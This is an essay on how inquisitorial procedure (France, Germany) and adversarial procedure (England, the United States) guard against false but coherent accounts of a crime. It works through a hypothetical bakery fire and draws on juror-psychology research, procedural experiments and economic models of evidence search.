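# Inquisitorial and adversarial trials as protections against false stories

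## Two ways of finding facts, and how a false story gets through

A criminal court has to decide what happened when none of its members saw it. Legal systems organise this work in two broad ways. In an inquisitorial procedure, officials, often judges, gather the evidence and question the witnesses. In an adversarial procedure, the prosecution and defence do both and present their results to a largely passive decision-maker, usually a jury in serious cases. Most of continental Europe has an inquisitorial tradition, while England, the United States and other countries whose law comes from England's have an adversarial one. Lawyers have argued for well over a century about which gets closer to the truth.

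Both kinds of trial sometimes convict the innocent, in part through narrative error, which means accepting a false account because it is coherent and complete, even though the evidence does not establish it. In France's notorious Outreau affair, for example, investigators took real child abuse by a few adults and built from it an account of a network that had never existed. Ordinary facts in a persuasive order can be enough to cause this error, even without a forged document or a lying witness.

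### Why a coherent story convinces

Suppose a bakery burns down at night and the lodger upstairs dies. The baker is in debt, and two months earlier he doubled his fire insurance. A neighbour tells the police that she saw his van outside just before the fire, but he says he was at home in bed. These facts easily fit a story in which a man short of money raises his insurance, burns down his shop and lies about where he was.

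Now suppose he is innocent, and old wiring started the fire. His bank had required the extra insurance for a loan. The neighbour saw a pale van, and came to think of it as the baker's only after an officer asked her about the baker's van. Nobody has lied, and most of the evidence against him is true.

The psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie studied how jurors get from evidence to verdict. According to their "story model", a juror hears testimony in a jumbled order, arranges it into a narrative of what happened, fills the gaps from general knowledge, and then judges the narrative instead of the separate items. In *The O.J. Simpson Stories* (1996), Hastie and Pennington write that whether a juror accepts a story depends on its coverage, which is how much of the evidence presented at trial it accounts for, and its coherence. A coherent story is consistent, meaning that it doesn't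 contradict itself; plausible, given what the juror thinks typically happens in the world; and complete, with motives and intentions joining its episodes. The juror's confidence also depends on uniqueness, because a juror who sees a second coherent story believes the first one less.

Experiments support the model. When Pennington and Hastie varied how easily mock jurors could build a story from the evidence, verdicts changed, even though the jurors remembered the evidence equally well in every version. Mock jurors did not always reason this way, however. When they had to give a judgment after each block of evidence, they behaved more as if they were adding up separate items.

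None of these tests measures truth directly. Coverage concerns only the evidence brought to court, so a bank letter that nobody looked for doesn't reduce the coverage of the story of the baker's guilt. Jurors supply much of a story's completeness themselves by inferring motives. Plausibility varies with the listener. In the 1995 murder trial of the former football star O.J. Simpson, the defence suggested that a racist detective had planted evidence. Hastie and Pennington argued that Black jurors, having more experience of police misconduct, would find this more plausible than white jurors would. Their essay is a reconstruction from jurors' later remarks, and they call it speculative, but even without this example, two honest people can hear the same account and differ on how likely it sounds.

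Checking an account for coherence is still useful, because a contradiction is a good reason to doubt it. But the absence of contradictions is much weaker evidence that the account is true, especially when the people who collected the evidence already had the story in mind.

### The bakery fire in France

In France the police would begin the inquiry under a public prosecutor. A fire that kills counts as a *crime*, the most serious of the three classes of offence in French law. A judicial investigation is optional for the middle class but compulsory for a *crime*, according to the Ministère de la Justice's *Le juge d'instruction* (2026). The prosecutor would therefore have to pass the case to an investigating judge, the *juge d'instruction*, who runs the inquiry and must look for evidence of both guilt and innocence.

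This judge can question the baker and the neighbour, appoint a fire expert and demand the bank's records. If there are serious or consistent signs of guilt, the judge can place the baker under formal investigation, which gives him the right to have a lawyer and to request particular inquiries. A separate judge decides whether to detain him before trial. The investigating chamber, a panel of the appeal court, reviews both judges' decisions.

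One investigating judge told an inquiry by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, that others had to carry out most investigative acts, including phone taps. The results go into the case file, or *dossier*, which is the written record of the investigation. The judge's office keeps the file, and the lawyers on both sides can read it.

At the end of the investigation, the judge either drops the case or sends it to trial. According to the Ministère de la Justice, judges dropped the case against 8,217 of the 30,762 suspects whose investigations ended in 2025, or about 27%. Investigations lasted three years on average, and those ending in dismissal took longer. These figures don't measure how many of the dismissed suspects were innocent, or how many innocent people went on to trial.

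The baker would face an assize court. Its presiding judge has studied the case file and leads the questioning. Damaska, in *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision* (1975), described the usual continental sequence. The witness first gives an account in his or her own words, then the judge asks questions, and the parties come last, with "only a few informational crumbs" left to them. French lawyers have since gained the right to question witnesses directly, but the presiding judge still goes first. Three professional judges then decide guilt together with six jurors, who have not read the file. For somewhat less serious crimes, five professional judges now decide without a jury.

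Damaška, a legal scholar who knew both traditions, thought that the file and the active judge go together. Nobody can question a witness usefully without some idea of the case and the witness's part in it, so a judge who asks the questions has to read about the case first.

### The same fire in England and the United States

In England, police detectives would investigate the fire without a judge directing them. They too have a duty to follow lines of inquiry that point away from the suspect. The Crown Prosecution Service decides on the charge. The court has no common file to work from. The prosecution prepares its own case and must disclose material that might undermine it or help the defence, while the baker's lawyers look for whatever else they need.

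At trial the prosecution's barrister calls the neighbour and takes her through her evidence. The baker's barrister then cross-examines her (questions her on behalf of the side she has testified against) and may ask when she first thought that the van was the baker's. The judge controls the proceedings and explains the law, but twelve jurors who have read nothing in advance decide by themselves whether the baker is guilty.

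An American trial has much the same structure. Freedman (1998), in *Our Constitutionalized Adversary System*, cites professional standards that explicitly require a defence lawyer to investigate the facts promptly, even when the client has admitted guilt. The client may be wrong about what the law counts as a crime, or the lawyer may find something that reduces the sentence.

### What the two labels leave out

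These procedures are for grave cases that go through every stage, and few cases do. French prosecutors received 4,562,900 complaints and police reports in 2025, while investigating judges received 16,350 new cases, according to the Ministère de la Justice's *Fiche de synthèse annuelle 2025 sur les indicateurs statistiques pénaux* (2026). Prosecutors took 664,768 suspects to court or to an investigating judge, and 34,989 of them, about 5%, went to an investigating judge, according to the ministry's *Le traitement des mis en cause par les parquets* (2026). The investigating judge's role has also shrunk. In *Question écrite n° 80347*, Bousquet, a member of parliament, put the number of new investigations in 2005 at 32,721, twice the 2025 figure.

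More than half of those 664,768 suspects took one of two short routes. Of these, 129,344 went through a guilty-plea procedure, and 215,248 through a penal order, in which a judge rules on the papers without a hearing. In *The Search for Truth*, a criticism of the American system, the American trial judge Marvin Frankel (1975) could still call plea bargaining "substantially unique to the United States", but the guilty plea has since become routine in France.

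Guilty pleas are almost universal in the United States. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guilty Pleas and Trials by Type of Crime* covers 66,662 federal cases in fiscal year 2025, and 97.7% of them ended in a guilty plea. Even among murder cases, the share was about three-quarters. State courts handle far more crime than federal courts, but the pattern is similar. In North Carolina, the UNC School of Government's *Highlights from the 2024 Sentencing Commission Statistical Report* reports that 498 of 26,079 felony convictions, about 2%, came from jury trials. If the baker pleads guilty to avoid a longer sentence, no jury hears the neighbour, and the only test of the neighbour's story is whatever checking the baker's lawyer did before advising him.

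The inquisitorial tradition does not depend on an investigating judge either. Germany abolished the office in 1975. Its prosecutors direct investigations and must seek exculpatory evidence, meaning evidence that points towards innocence. At trial, the presiding judge reads the file and questions witnesses. Italy went further. Its code of 1989 abolished the investigating judge, had the parties question witnesses and kept most of the investigation file from the trial court, although later rulings and amendments alternately loosened and tightened that restriction.

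So a country can change who searches for evidence without changing who asks the questions at trial. Damaska thought that whether one side or two collect the evidence makes far more difference than how lawyers or judges examine witnesses in court. He offered no measurements to support this, but anyone designing a procedure should at least treat the two as separate decisions.

### The neutral official and the contest

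The best argument for an official inquiry begins with the lawyers' motives. When two parties flatly contradict each other about a fact, one of them is wrong, and that party's lawyer has a professional reason to keep the court from finding out. Frankel complained that American courts leave most investigation to "paid partisans", wait passively for what they bring, and almost never know what the parties have chosen to leave out. Damaska pointed out that a witness who rehearses with a lawyer before trial may also fill gaps in memory with what the lawyer seems to expect, and later mistake the additions for real memories.

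An official who gains nothing from either verdict has no such reason to distort. That official has a duty to look for evidence on both sides and can use the state's power to demand documents, and so can obtain the bank's letter even if the baker's lawyer doesn't think of it. The legal scholar Peter Brett, whose argument Freedman reports in order to answer it, thought this freedom to pursue material that neither party wants to present mattered more than everything else in the comparison.

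The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller gave the classic reply, which Freedman quotes at length. He argued that even a diligent and unprejudiced investigator needs a provisional theory of the case to tell which testimony is relevant. When a familiar pattern appears early, the investigator labels the case to fit it and keeps that label, and anything that contradicts it "is received with diverted attention". Fuller thought a contest was the only effective remedy, because each side has a reason to keep arguing for its own reading of the case until the decider has heard both.

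This argument is strong because it holds even if the official acts in good faith. If the work of investigating itself leads to early commitment, a legal duty to consider both sides may not prevent it. Boštjan Zupančič, who clerked for investigating judges in Ljubljana, gave Freedman an example. The judge opens a file that contains only a police report and a prosecutor's request, and so starts with a hypothesis of guilt to verify. This is only one clerk's experience, but Damaska, who was not an advocate of adversarial trials, saw the same danger in any judge who must read the file before asking questions. He also noted that much of what psychologists then believed on the subject was intuition. Later experiments on bias have tested parts of it.

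Fuller's argument covers only the person who hears the case, but English and American detectives also settle on suspects early, long before any hearing. If the defendant pleads guilty, there is no hearing to counter their error. A contest between two sides can also damage a true account. The defence lawyer usually supplies a second story, so that the first loses what the story model calls uniqueness. A skilful second story lowers confidence in the first whether the first is true or false. This may be acceptable to a court that fears convicting the innocent above all, but it is harder to accept for someone who wants the most accurate answer.

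The two claims therefore concern different dangers. Neutrality removes a motive to mislead, while a contest challenges a conclusion reached too soon. The choice between them depends on which danger is greater in the setting and whether a procedure can guard against one without making the other more likely.

### Four chances to stop a false story

A procedure can act against a false story at four points, and a country may do well at one and badly at another.

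A legal system can avoid producing the false story. In the bakery case, the chance to do so comes in the first interview, when an officer asks the neighbour either what she saw or whether she saw the baker's van. The effect of a careless question is hard to undo, because her later statements will sound sincere and agree with one another.

An investigation can expose the false story before trial, but somebody has to ask the bank why the insurance went up or send an electrician to look at the wiring. In France, the investigating judge can order these inquiries and the defence can request them. In England and the United States, they are left to the police and prosecutors, who may already be satisfied with their case, or to the defence, which may lack the money. Exposing the story at this stage spares the baker a trial and perhaps years in detention.

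It can reject the story at trial, through questioning of the neighbour, testimony from a rival expert, or a decider who notices that no one has established how the fire began. Fuller had this stage in mind, and most public argument concerns it. By then the story is at its most polished, because the prosecution has had months to put it in order.

Finally, an appeal can correct a false story after the verdict. France has allowed appeals against assize verdicts only since 2001, but the appeal is a full retrial, in which new judges and jurors hear the witnesses again. The English Court of Appeal does not normally rehear the case. It decides whether the conviction is unsafe. A baker who can show no legal mistake will usually need fresh evidence that the jury never saw, such as the bank's letter.

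## Who should search for the evidence: one official or two rival parties

In France, defence lawyers have to ask the investigating judge for the inquiries they want, and the judge can refuse. English or American lawyers can look for witnesses without a judge's permission, but they need time and money, and many defence lawyers have little of either.

### The case for one official

The argument for having one official search for the evidence assumes that the official is neutral, is publicly funded, has a duty to look for evidence on both sides, and keeps a complete case file. If all four assumptions hold, whoever decides the case should receive the evidence on each side in roughly the proportions in which it exists.

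German prosecutors seem to come close to the neutral ideal. *Adversarial Inquisitions* (Findley, 2012) cites research by Shawn Boyne, who found that most German prosecutors do not regard convictions as victories or acquittals as losses. They do not rehearse witnesses, and they may recommend an acquittal at the end of a trial. One American prosecutor's office, by contrast, paid its lawyers bonuses for convictions.

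A tradition of neutrality can weaken, however. Findley also cites Chrisje Brants, who wrote that a substantial number of Dutch prosecutors had come to see themselves as crime fighters, and that the media pressed them for convictions in well-known cases. David Johnson admired Japanese prosecutors' commitment to finding the truth, but he found that some of them doctored case files and conducted brutal interrogations to get confessions. Japanese trials are formally adversarial, so his findings are better evidence about officials than about inquisitorial procedure. Neither writer gives a rate, but an official with no money at stake can evidently still want a particular result.

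Demougin and Deffains (2008), in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, compared the two procedures in an economic model. The adversarial procedure delivered any given level of justice at a lower social cost. The inquisitorial procedure could still be better, because the state controls all the spending on investigation, while a defendant in an adversarial trial can spend only what he has.

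But someone must decide what to spend the money on, and an official who is sure that the baker lit the fire won't order an electrician's report on the bakery's wiring, even though it would be cheap. Martin Killias, whose account of Switzerland Findley uses, writes that Swiss police often devote a lot of resources to ruling out anyone else's involvement. They do so partly because the defence can ask for more investigation. Official inquiries may therefore be thorough partly because they might be challenged.

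The duty to look for evidence of innocence is the weakest of the four premises because it is hard to enforce. A reviewing court can read what is in the file but has to guess what an investigator never looked for. American prosecutors already have a professional duty to "seek justice, not merely to convict", and Findley doubts that a stronger version would change much, since prosecutors would say they already comply. Even a judge with no part in the investigation can shut down an inquiry. A state judge in Pennsylvania refused a DNA test to a prisoner named Godschalk, believing the evidence of guilt was overwhelming. A federal court later ordered the test, though it considered the chance that it would help him remote, and the result cleared him.

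Continental defence lawyers see more of the prosecution's evidence before trial than American ones do. In Switzerland and the Netherlands they may read the prosecution's complete file, whereas American prosecutors can keep much of their evidence secret until trial. But a file contains only what investigators thought worth recording, and it can make one person's guess look like several people's finding. The 2025 paper *Biased and Biasing* describes a "bias cascade", in which one person's hypothesis passes to the next person who handles the case. If a fire expert hears about the baker's debts before looking at the burnt shop, the expert's report will look like an independent check on the police theory, but it won't be one. The paper recommends that the expert examine the scene and write down a hypothesis before learning what the police think.

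### Teaching investigators to doubt themselves

All this matters more because investigators find it hard to doubt their own theories. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, notice and trust evidence that fits what one already believes. Experiments have found it in both police officers and lay people, and an arrest can make it worse. When people preparing questions for a suspect believed that the police had already apprehended him, they trusted him less and prepared more questions that presumed guilt. So when officials detain somebody on early evidence, that decision can bias how they gather the rest.

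*What happened and what proves you wrong?* (Lenz, Zohrevand and colleagues, 2026) describes a method Dutch police have developed that shifts attention from finding a suspect to reconstructing what happened from the available evidence. According to a review the paper cites, warning investigators about bias is not enough, and it is more useful to have them consider why their theory might be wrong.

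Telling investigators to consider the opposite of what they believe may help them think of other explanations. In *Have you considered the opposite?*, Fahsing, Rachlew and May gave this instruction to some of 100 sworn police officers, and compared the alternative hypotheses that officers wrote down with and without it. They describe the instruction's effect as promising. The result is modest, because an officer who writes down an alternative hypothesis may still not investigate it.

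The results are less encouraging for accusations of abuse. In *The use of alternative scenarios* (2023), undergraduates acted as expert witnesses and read a file on an alleged case of child sexual abuse. In the first experiment, with 150 participants, the researchers encouraged some students to consider other explanations, such as fabrication. These students were no more sceptical of the alleged victim's testimony than the others were. The researchers found some evidence that considering alternatives made people more sceptical of the suspect's guilt, but only after pooling the results with those of a second experiment on 205 students. Scepticism also makes judgments less accurate when the accusation is true.

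Requiring investigators to write down a rival account takes almost no effort, and a reviewer can later compare that account with the inquiries they then made. But these studies don't justify relying on this requirement. Findley thinks that someone else has to question the investigators' conclusion, and that this person should have an interest in the opposite one.

### What a partisan searcher finds

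A defence lawyer has that interest, so if the bank's letter would clear the baker, his lawyer has every reason to look for it. Brants compares this with science, where researchers try to disprove a theory instead of merely checking that it has support. The contest works only if both sides have comparable means and access to the facts. A drawback, which Frankel complained of, is that partisans don't pass on what hurts their clients.

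*Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (Lind, Thibaut and Walker, 1973) measured both how people search for evidence and how they pass it on. In the experiment, 104 first-year law students acted as lawyers in a criminal case. Adams had stabbed his friend Zemp with a piece of glass after Zemp knocked him down in a tavern and threw something at him, and the only issue was whether Adams had acted in self-defence. The students had five opportunities to buy facts about the case. They paid in points, which they believed would affect their earnings, and each fact cost more than the last, much as real inquiries get harder as they go on.

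Half the students were partisans, whose pay depended partly on winning for one of the two men. The rest had to help the judge reach "as fair and accurate a decision as possible". The researchers told each student which role the opposing lawyer had. They fixed the share of facts favouring each student's side at 25%, 50% or 75%, without telling the students.

When half or more of the facts were favourable, partisans and neutral lawyers searched about equally hard. When only a quarter were, the partisans bought 26 facts on average and the neutral lawyers about 20. Partisans then presented almost nothing that hurt their own side, while neutral lawyers passed on the same mix that they had found. Lind and colleagues combined the students' presentations into pairs to see what would reach the decider:

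| Mix of facts found | Two neutral lawyers | Two partisans | One partisan, one neutral lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | about 50–50 | about 50–50 | 60–40 for the partisan |
| 25–75 | about 25–75 | about 36–64 | about 33–67 if the partisan had the weaker side; 12–88 if the partisan had the stronger side |

The lawyers' averages explain the 36–64 split. When both lawyers were partisan, the one with the weaker case bought 27.5 facts, and about seven of these, a quarter, were helpful. The one with the stronger case bought 17, and about thirteen were helpful. If each presents only the helpful facts, the decider sees seven against thirteen, or roughly 35–65. So the shift came partly from one lawyer searching longer and partly from the other stopping early, although the early stopping was not statistically reliable on its own.

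Whether this skew is welcome depends on why the early evidence was lopsided. If investigators happened to collect an unrepresentative sample, as they did against the baker, the defence lawyer's extra searching partly corrects the error, which two neutral lawyers would have passed on. If the evidence is lopsided because the defendant is guilty, the defence lawyer also searches harder, which makes a strong case look weaker than it is. Rivalry did not give the decider more facts overall, as pairs of every kind presented about 18 to 20 different facts.

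In a 1977 review of the book that collected Thibaut and Walker's experiments, Diamond and Zeisel objected that each student had only one case, whereas a public defender has many and might respond to an unpromising one by seeking a plea bargain and spending the time on a client with better prospects. The objection is serious because the partisans in the experiments searched harder only when their cases looked bad. Diamond and Zeisel also thought that the book's versions of the two systems differed more than the real ones do, since lawyers suggest most of the evidence in European courts too.

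Partisans can also alter evidence while collecting it. Findley cites an experiment by Blair Sheppard and Neil Vidmar in which witnesses watched a film of a fight and then spoke to a person playing a lawyer. When they testified later, their accounts had shifted in favour of that lawyer's side. Two rival parties may therefore each distort testimony that a careful official would have collected accurately.

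### Who knows about the hidden fact

In the 1973 experiment, anyone willing to pay could buy more facts. In real disputes, one side often knows something damaging and keeps quiet. Michael Block, Jeffrey Parker and colleagues ran experiments to test which procedure brings such facts out. *Deterrence, settlement, and litigation under adversarial versus inquisitorial systems* (Guerra, Maraki and colleagues, 2022) summarises them. Two parties brought a dispute before a referee. In the adversarial version, the parties were in charge of developing and presenting the facts, and the referee stayed passive until the decision. In the inquisitorial version, the referee ran the inquiry and treated the parties as interested witnesses. The party who deserved to lose, "Mr. Wrong", held information that would discredit him.

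When this information was entirely private to Mr. Wrong, the inquisitorial version revealed more and led to more accurate decisions. The researchers then gave his opponent, "Mr. Right", a clue to what Mr. Wrong was hiding, and the adversarial version did better. This is probably because a party with a clue knows what to ask, while a referee without one may never ask the right question. A party without a clue doesn't know what to ask either, and an opponent who controls his own presentation can leave out the unfavorable fact.

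Both situations occur in the bakery case. The baker knows why his insurance went up, so he can send his lawyer to the bank, but he doesn't know how the officer worded the question about the van. Someone accused of a crime that never took place may be worse off, with no idea why the accuser is saying these things or where to start looking. The experiments suggest that an official who can question everybody is better at exposing falsehoods like that. But they generously assume a referee with no theory to defend. In a criminal case, the investigators themselves may hold the fact that is awkward for their own case.

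Some hidden facts never come out, and the decider then has to interpret the silence. In *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, Shin compared an arbitrator who investigates personally with one who lets the parties make their cases. In his model, the adversarial procedure was strictly superior, even when the investigating arbitrator was on average as well informed as the two parties. The model also predicts that an adversarial decider will be more accurate when one party knows more than the other.

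Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, tested this on cases from the earlier experiments in which the decisive fact never emerged. Contrary to the prediction, the inquisitorial referees were more accurate. Guerra and colleagues report that the adversarial referees had a stronger tendency to divide the stake equally. A criminal court can't split the difference, but a judge or juror who wants to is in doubt, and doubt should lead to acquittal. A tendency that reduces accuracy in a dispute over money might therefore protect an innocent defendant.

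### Paying one person to look both ways

Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole showed in 1999, in a model they called "Advocates", that relying on a single searcher would be a problem even without the bias discussed so far. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) restates and extends the model.

Suppose the baker's insurer is deciding his claim. There may be evidence in his favour, such as a wiring fault, and there may be evidence against him. Searching for either kind costs an investigator K, say €1,000 worth of effort, and succeeds with probability x, say 30%. The insurer pays in full if only favourable evidence turns up, refuses the claim if only unfavourable evidence does, and pays half if both kinds or neither turn up. No outsider can verify how hard an investigator worked or what the evidence was worth, so the insurer can tie the investigator's pay only to the decision.

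Now consider one investigator with both tasks. If he does nothing, the insurer pays half. If he works hard and finds good evidence on both sides, the insurer again pays half. The two discoveries cancel out, and he earns the same as if he had stayed at home. To get any work out of him, the insurer must offer a bonus, w, for a clear decision either way. Searching one side produces a clear decision with probability x. Searching both produces one only if exactly one search succeeds, which has probability 2x(1 − x). He will search both sides only if

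2x(1 − x)w − 2K ≥ xw − K, which means w ≥ K / [x(1 − 2x)].

With these numbers, the bonus must be at least €8,333. At that minimum, the insurer pays an average of €3,500 for work that costs €2,000. If each search has at least a 50% chance of success, no bonus is large enough. Even a large enough bonus works only if he commits to both searches at the start. If he can stop after finding something on one side, he will, because a second discovery would lose him the bonus.

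The insurer can instead hire two people and reward one only for full payment and the other only for refusal. Each earns the bonus if his own search succeeds and his opponent's fails, which happens with probability x(1 − x). A bonus of K / [x(1 − x)], or €4,762, is just enough to make searching worthwhile. Each receives €1,000 on average, so the insurer gets both searches at cost.

Beniers and colleagues found that this result depends on timing. They gave each advocate two chances to search, with any discovery becoming known in between. If evidence against the baker turns up early, the baker's advocate can at best save half the claim, and she will keep searching only if that outcome also earns her something. But the insurer also pays half when nobody finds anything, so she will sometimes be paid for doing nothing. If evidence for each side exists with probability 60% and each attempt finds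 existing evidence half the time, each advocate receives almost €3,000 more than the effort costs, according to their formula. The insurer can reduce the overpayment by having one advocate search first and setting the other's bonus based on what the first found. That takes longer, or leaves less time for each search.

The "Advocates" model fits a criminal investigation only in part. It assumes that nobody can hide or forge evidence, which removes the main complaint about partisan lawyers. *Adversarial Decision Making* includes some of their partisanship by letting each party choose which interpretation of the evidence to put to the court. A more extreme interpretation is less likely to win but worth more if it does, and the resulting decisions are biased compared with those of a neutral inquirer. The "Advocates" model also leaves out professional pride. Investigating judges draw a salary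 whichever way the case goes, and many surely want to get it right. But I don't expect the problem to disappear for an official whose reputation depends on clear results, because an inquiry that finds strong evidence on both sides can look, from outside, much like one that found nothing.

Rivalry also costs the parties money. Guerra and colleagues ran an experiment in which two litigants could each spend money to win a civil dispute. The deserving party received a head start, which represented the judge's own findings and was larger in more inquisitorial versions. People spent less in the inquisitorial version, and defendants who had been careful won more often. But because the head start always went to the party in the right, the experiment did not test what happens when a judge believes a false story.

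### When one rival cannot afford to search

Rival parties can compete to find evidence only if both of them search for it. In a 1987 study cited by Findley, Michael McConville and Chester Mirsky found that court-appointed defence lawyers in New York City had investigated in 27% of homicide cases, 12% of other felonies and fewer than 8% of misdemeanours. These figures are old and come from one city, but in 2012 Findley still described American defence work as chronically underfunded. He added that crime laboratories work mostly or only for the police and prosecution.

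*Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) compares the two methods. In the model, a neutral official reports the average of the evidence, while a court that hears two parties judges by the difference between the best item each produces. Neither method is better in general, because the parties are better informed but the official is neutral. However, a party that examines fewer items will usually have a weaker best item to show. If the prosecution has examined a hundred items and the defence five, the court's impression will favour the prosecution even when the evidence as a whole is balanced.

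The 1973 experiment also supports this. When a partisan with the stronger side faced a neutral lawyer, evidence that was split 75–25 reached the decider split 88–12. A defence lawyer who hasn't investigated at all offers even less resistance. The defendant then has no official with a duty to look for evidence on his behalf and no partisan who has done so.

### One investigation under two rivals

Findley proposes to keep a single investigation and put both sides in charge of it. An accused person could choose between the ordinary American system and a new Office of Public Advocacy, whose lawyers would prosecute in some cases and defend in others. In each case a prosecutor and a defence lawyer would jointly supervise the continuing police inquiry, and police and laboratory analysts would answer to both. Witnesses would give their accounts with both sides present, so that neither could coach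 them. A defendant who chose the new system would have to accept its conflict of interest and share all evidence, but would keep the right to silence and to confidential talks with the defence lawyer.

He arrived at this after finding other reforms too weak. Tim Bakken had suggested that prosecutors should investigate faithfully whenever a defendant formally pleads "innocent" and gives up the right to silence. Michael and Lesley Risinger preferred to have a magistrate investigate until the charge and the parties take over afterward. Marvin Zalman objected that American judges have no expertise in investigating. Findley worried that a magistrate would be as prone to confirmation bias as anyone else.

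In the bakery case, Findley's scheme would let the defence lawyer send a detective to the bank at public expense. It would help less with the neighbour, whose first interview took place before there was a defendant to represent. Findley hopes police would question people more carefully from the start if they knew the defence would examine everything they did. This hope is reasonable, since research suggests people show less bias when they feel publicly accountable, but he describes the whole proposal as a thought experiment.

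One objection is that defendants would demand pointless inquiries. Findley replies that their lawyers would need the goodwill of colleagues and police, that the prosecution would see every result, and that a judge could stop abuses. But sharing the results could also deter innocent defendants from requesting inquiries. The baker's lawyer might want the baker's phone records but fear that they would place him near the shop, even if he was there for a harmless reason. An ordinary defence lawyer can often check privately first, but a cautious lawyer in the new office might not ask for the records.

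The scheme's need for goodwill is also a problem. Findley argues that only a zealous advocate can overcome an investigator's bias, yet he also wants a shared culture that softens the opposition between the two sides. A lawyer who will prosecute with the same detectives next month may not press them hard today. The scheme also gives defence lawyers access to investigators but no more time. With New York's caseloads of the 1980s, many would probably have accepted whatever the police first proposed.

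Much also depends on what happens when the two lawyers disagree. Findley writes of inquiries made at their joint request. If that means the prosecutor must consent, the defence would again have to ask for permission. Elsewhere he says that defence requests need not go through a magistrate, and that the prosecutor could ask a court to block an abusive one. This reverses the French arrangement, in which the defence has to persuade the investigating judge that an inquiry is worth making. A country with investigating judges could adopt just this change, without creating a new office or asking its lawyers to change sides.

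## What the judge reads first and who questions the witnesses

How well a court judges the evidence investigators have gathered depends partly on what the judge or jury has read before the first witness speaks, and partly on whether they or the lawyers question the witnesses. The court's choice on either matter limits its options on the other.

### Knowing too much and knowing too little

In the French version of the bakery trial, the presiding judge has read about the baker's debts, the doubled insurance and the neighbour's statement. The judge needs this knowledge to question her well, but Damaska shared Fuller's worry that it leads to an early theory of the case. That theory influences what the judge asks, often without his noticing. Most judges know about this danger, which helps, but Damaska did not believe that awareness could remove it. Some continental lawyers familiar with English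 and American trials called the questioning judge's position "psychologically unbearable".

Here the judge will probably ask the neighbour how good the light was and how far away she stood. He is less likely to ask how the van came up in her police interview. The officer's question caused the mistake in this case, but the file the judge has read typically summarises what a witness knows, and a summary can leave the question out.

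English jurors have read nothing beforehand, so they can put off forming a theory for longer. But they hear only what the neighbour says in answer to the lawyers' fairly narrow questions, and sometimes both sides prefer to leave a point out. A juror who wants to know about it can't ask her directly, and if the point comes up during deliberation, it is often too late. The judge may question her, but an appeal court can overturn the verdict if he intervenes too much, and without a file he often doesn't know what to ask.

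People who start out knowing nothing about a case do not stay open-minded for long, either. Scientific American's *Tentative Verdicts Distort Jurors' Final Decisions* reports that Kurt Carlson and Edward Russo found a clear tendency for jurors' tentative leanings to colour their view of new evidence. Their tests began with an experiment on 126 people. A judge can also be biased without reading a file first. Damaska quotes the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who thought that judges get used to seeing criminals and so become prejudiced against the accused in general.

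Even so, an early leaning does more damage in a judge who asks the questions than in a juror. A juror who leans towards guilt may misjudge the neighbour's evidence, but the baker's barrister still decides what to ask her. When the presiding judge leans the same way, the useful question may never come up.

### Fifty facts about a tavern fight

Fuller had argued that a contest keeps whoever decides the case from settling too early on a familiar explanation. In 1972 John Thibaut, Laurens Walker and Allan Lind tested this claim with college students as judges. The students had to decide whether a man attacked in a tavern had used more force to defend himself than the law allows. The discovery experiment they published a year later used a similar fight.

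The researchers wrote fifty short statements of fact, twenty-five that made the force look justified and twenty-five that made it look unjustified. Before the trial, half of the students heard about other cases involving the same kind of act, which had been unlawful in most of them. This led those students to expect guilt. The other students did not hear about these cases.

The student judges only listened to the statements. In the adversarial version, two people sat at separate tables marked "prosecution" and "defense", and each read out the twenty-five statements that helped their side. In the inquisitorial version, one person read out all fifty, sorted into the same two groups. The researchers also varied which group came first.

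Among students with no implanted expectation, the number of presenters made no statistically significant difference to the verdicts. Students who expected guilt returned significantly more guilty verdicts when one person presented everything. This difference was largest partway through, when they had heard only the incriminating statements. The side presented last also had more influence on the verdict.

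Diamond and Zeisel's 1977 review, *Procedural Justice*, offers a plausible explanation. People expect a slant from a prosecutor and discount what they hear, but they may listen less critically to someone they think is balanced. This fits the result partway through the trial, when a prosecutor and a neutral presenter had read exactly the same twenty-five statements. The explanation also suggests that a case file that leans towards guilt may do more harm than a prosecutor's speech with the same content, because its readers think an impartial official wrote it.

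The researchers repeated some of their experiments in France, Germany and England. The foreign results that Diamond and Zeisel describe concern which procedures people prefer. In *Reactions to Procedural Models for Adjudicative Conflict Resolution*, 178 people in the United States, Britain, France and West Germany rated four procedures while imagining themselves as one of the parties. They generally preferred procedures that the parties controlled, even in countries whose own courts work differently. Their preference is a good reason to let parties speak, since people accept a verdict more easily if they think the hearing was fair, but it isn't evidence that the verdict is right. Lind (1982), in *Psychology of Courtroom Procedure*, reviewed the research on bias ten years after the experiment he had helped to run, and reported that adversarial procedures reduce some kinds of bias and increase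 others.

### Objections to the experiment

Damaska accepted the results but denied that they showed which procedure finds the truth. The students never weighed any evidence. They received fifty facts, which they were apparently meant to take as true, and nobody suggested that a witness might be lying or mistaken. He thought the experiment came closer to comparing two styles of closing speech.

The students' task also had no correct answer. Whether a man used too much force is a legal evaluation, and the researchers supplied no independent standard for it, so the students who followed their expectation of guilt might have been right. This is a real possibility because the researchers had created the expectation by telling students that most similar acts were unlawful. A court must not convict on that basis, but it is not an absurd basis for a guess about an evenly balanced case.

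Damaska also distinguished between making fewer mistakes and convicting fewer innocent people, two aims that are easy to confuse. Suppose 80 of 100 defendants are guilty. One procedure convicts 76 of them and 8 of the 20 innocent defendants, making 12 mistakes. Another convicts 64 of the guilty and only 2 of the innocent, making 18 mistakes. Many people would choose the second procedure, with good reason, even though it is less accurate. A procedure that only makes deciders more reluctant to convict will produce results like those of the second.

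Another weakness is that the case balanced twenty-five facts against twenty-five. When the facts are perfectly even, something else has to decide the case, so an implanted expectation has unusual power. The students were also not told to acquit if they had a reasonable doubt, and Damaska thought that telling them to do so might have removed the difference in results between one presenter and two.

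His most basic objection was that the experiment had no inquisitorial judge. In a continental trial the decider questions the witnesses, and every advantage claimed for the procedure depends on this, but the students were passive in both versions. The single presenter also had no counterpart in continental trials, which end with opposing speeches from the prosecution and the defence. The researchers had conceded that their two versions were only approximations. Diamond and Zeisel made a similar complaint about the whole series. They thought the inquisitorial version sometimes became a parody, and they suspected that the best procedure might lie between the extremes the researchers had tested.

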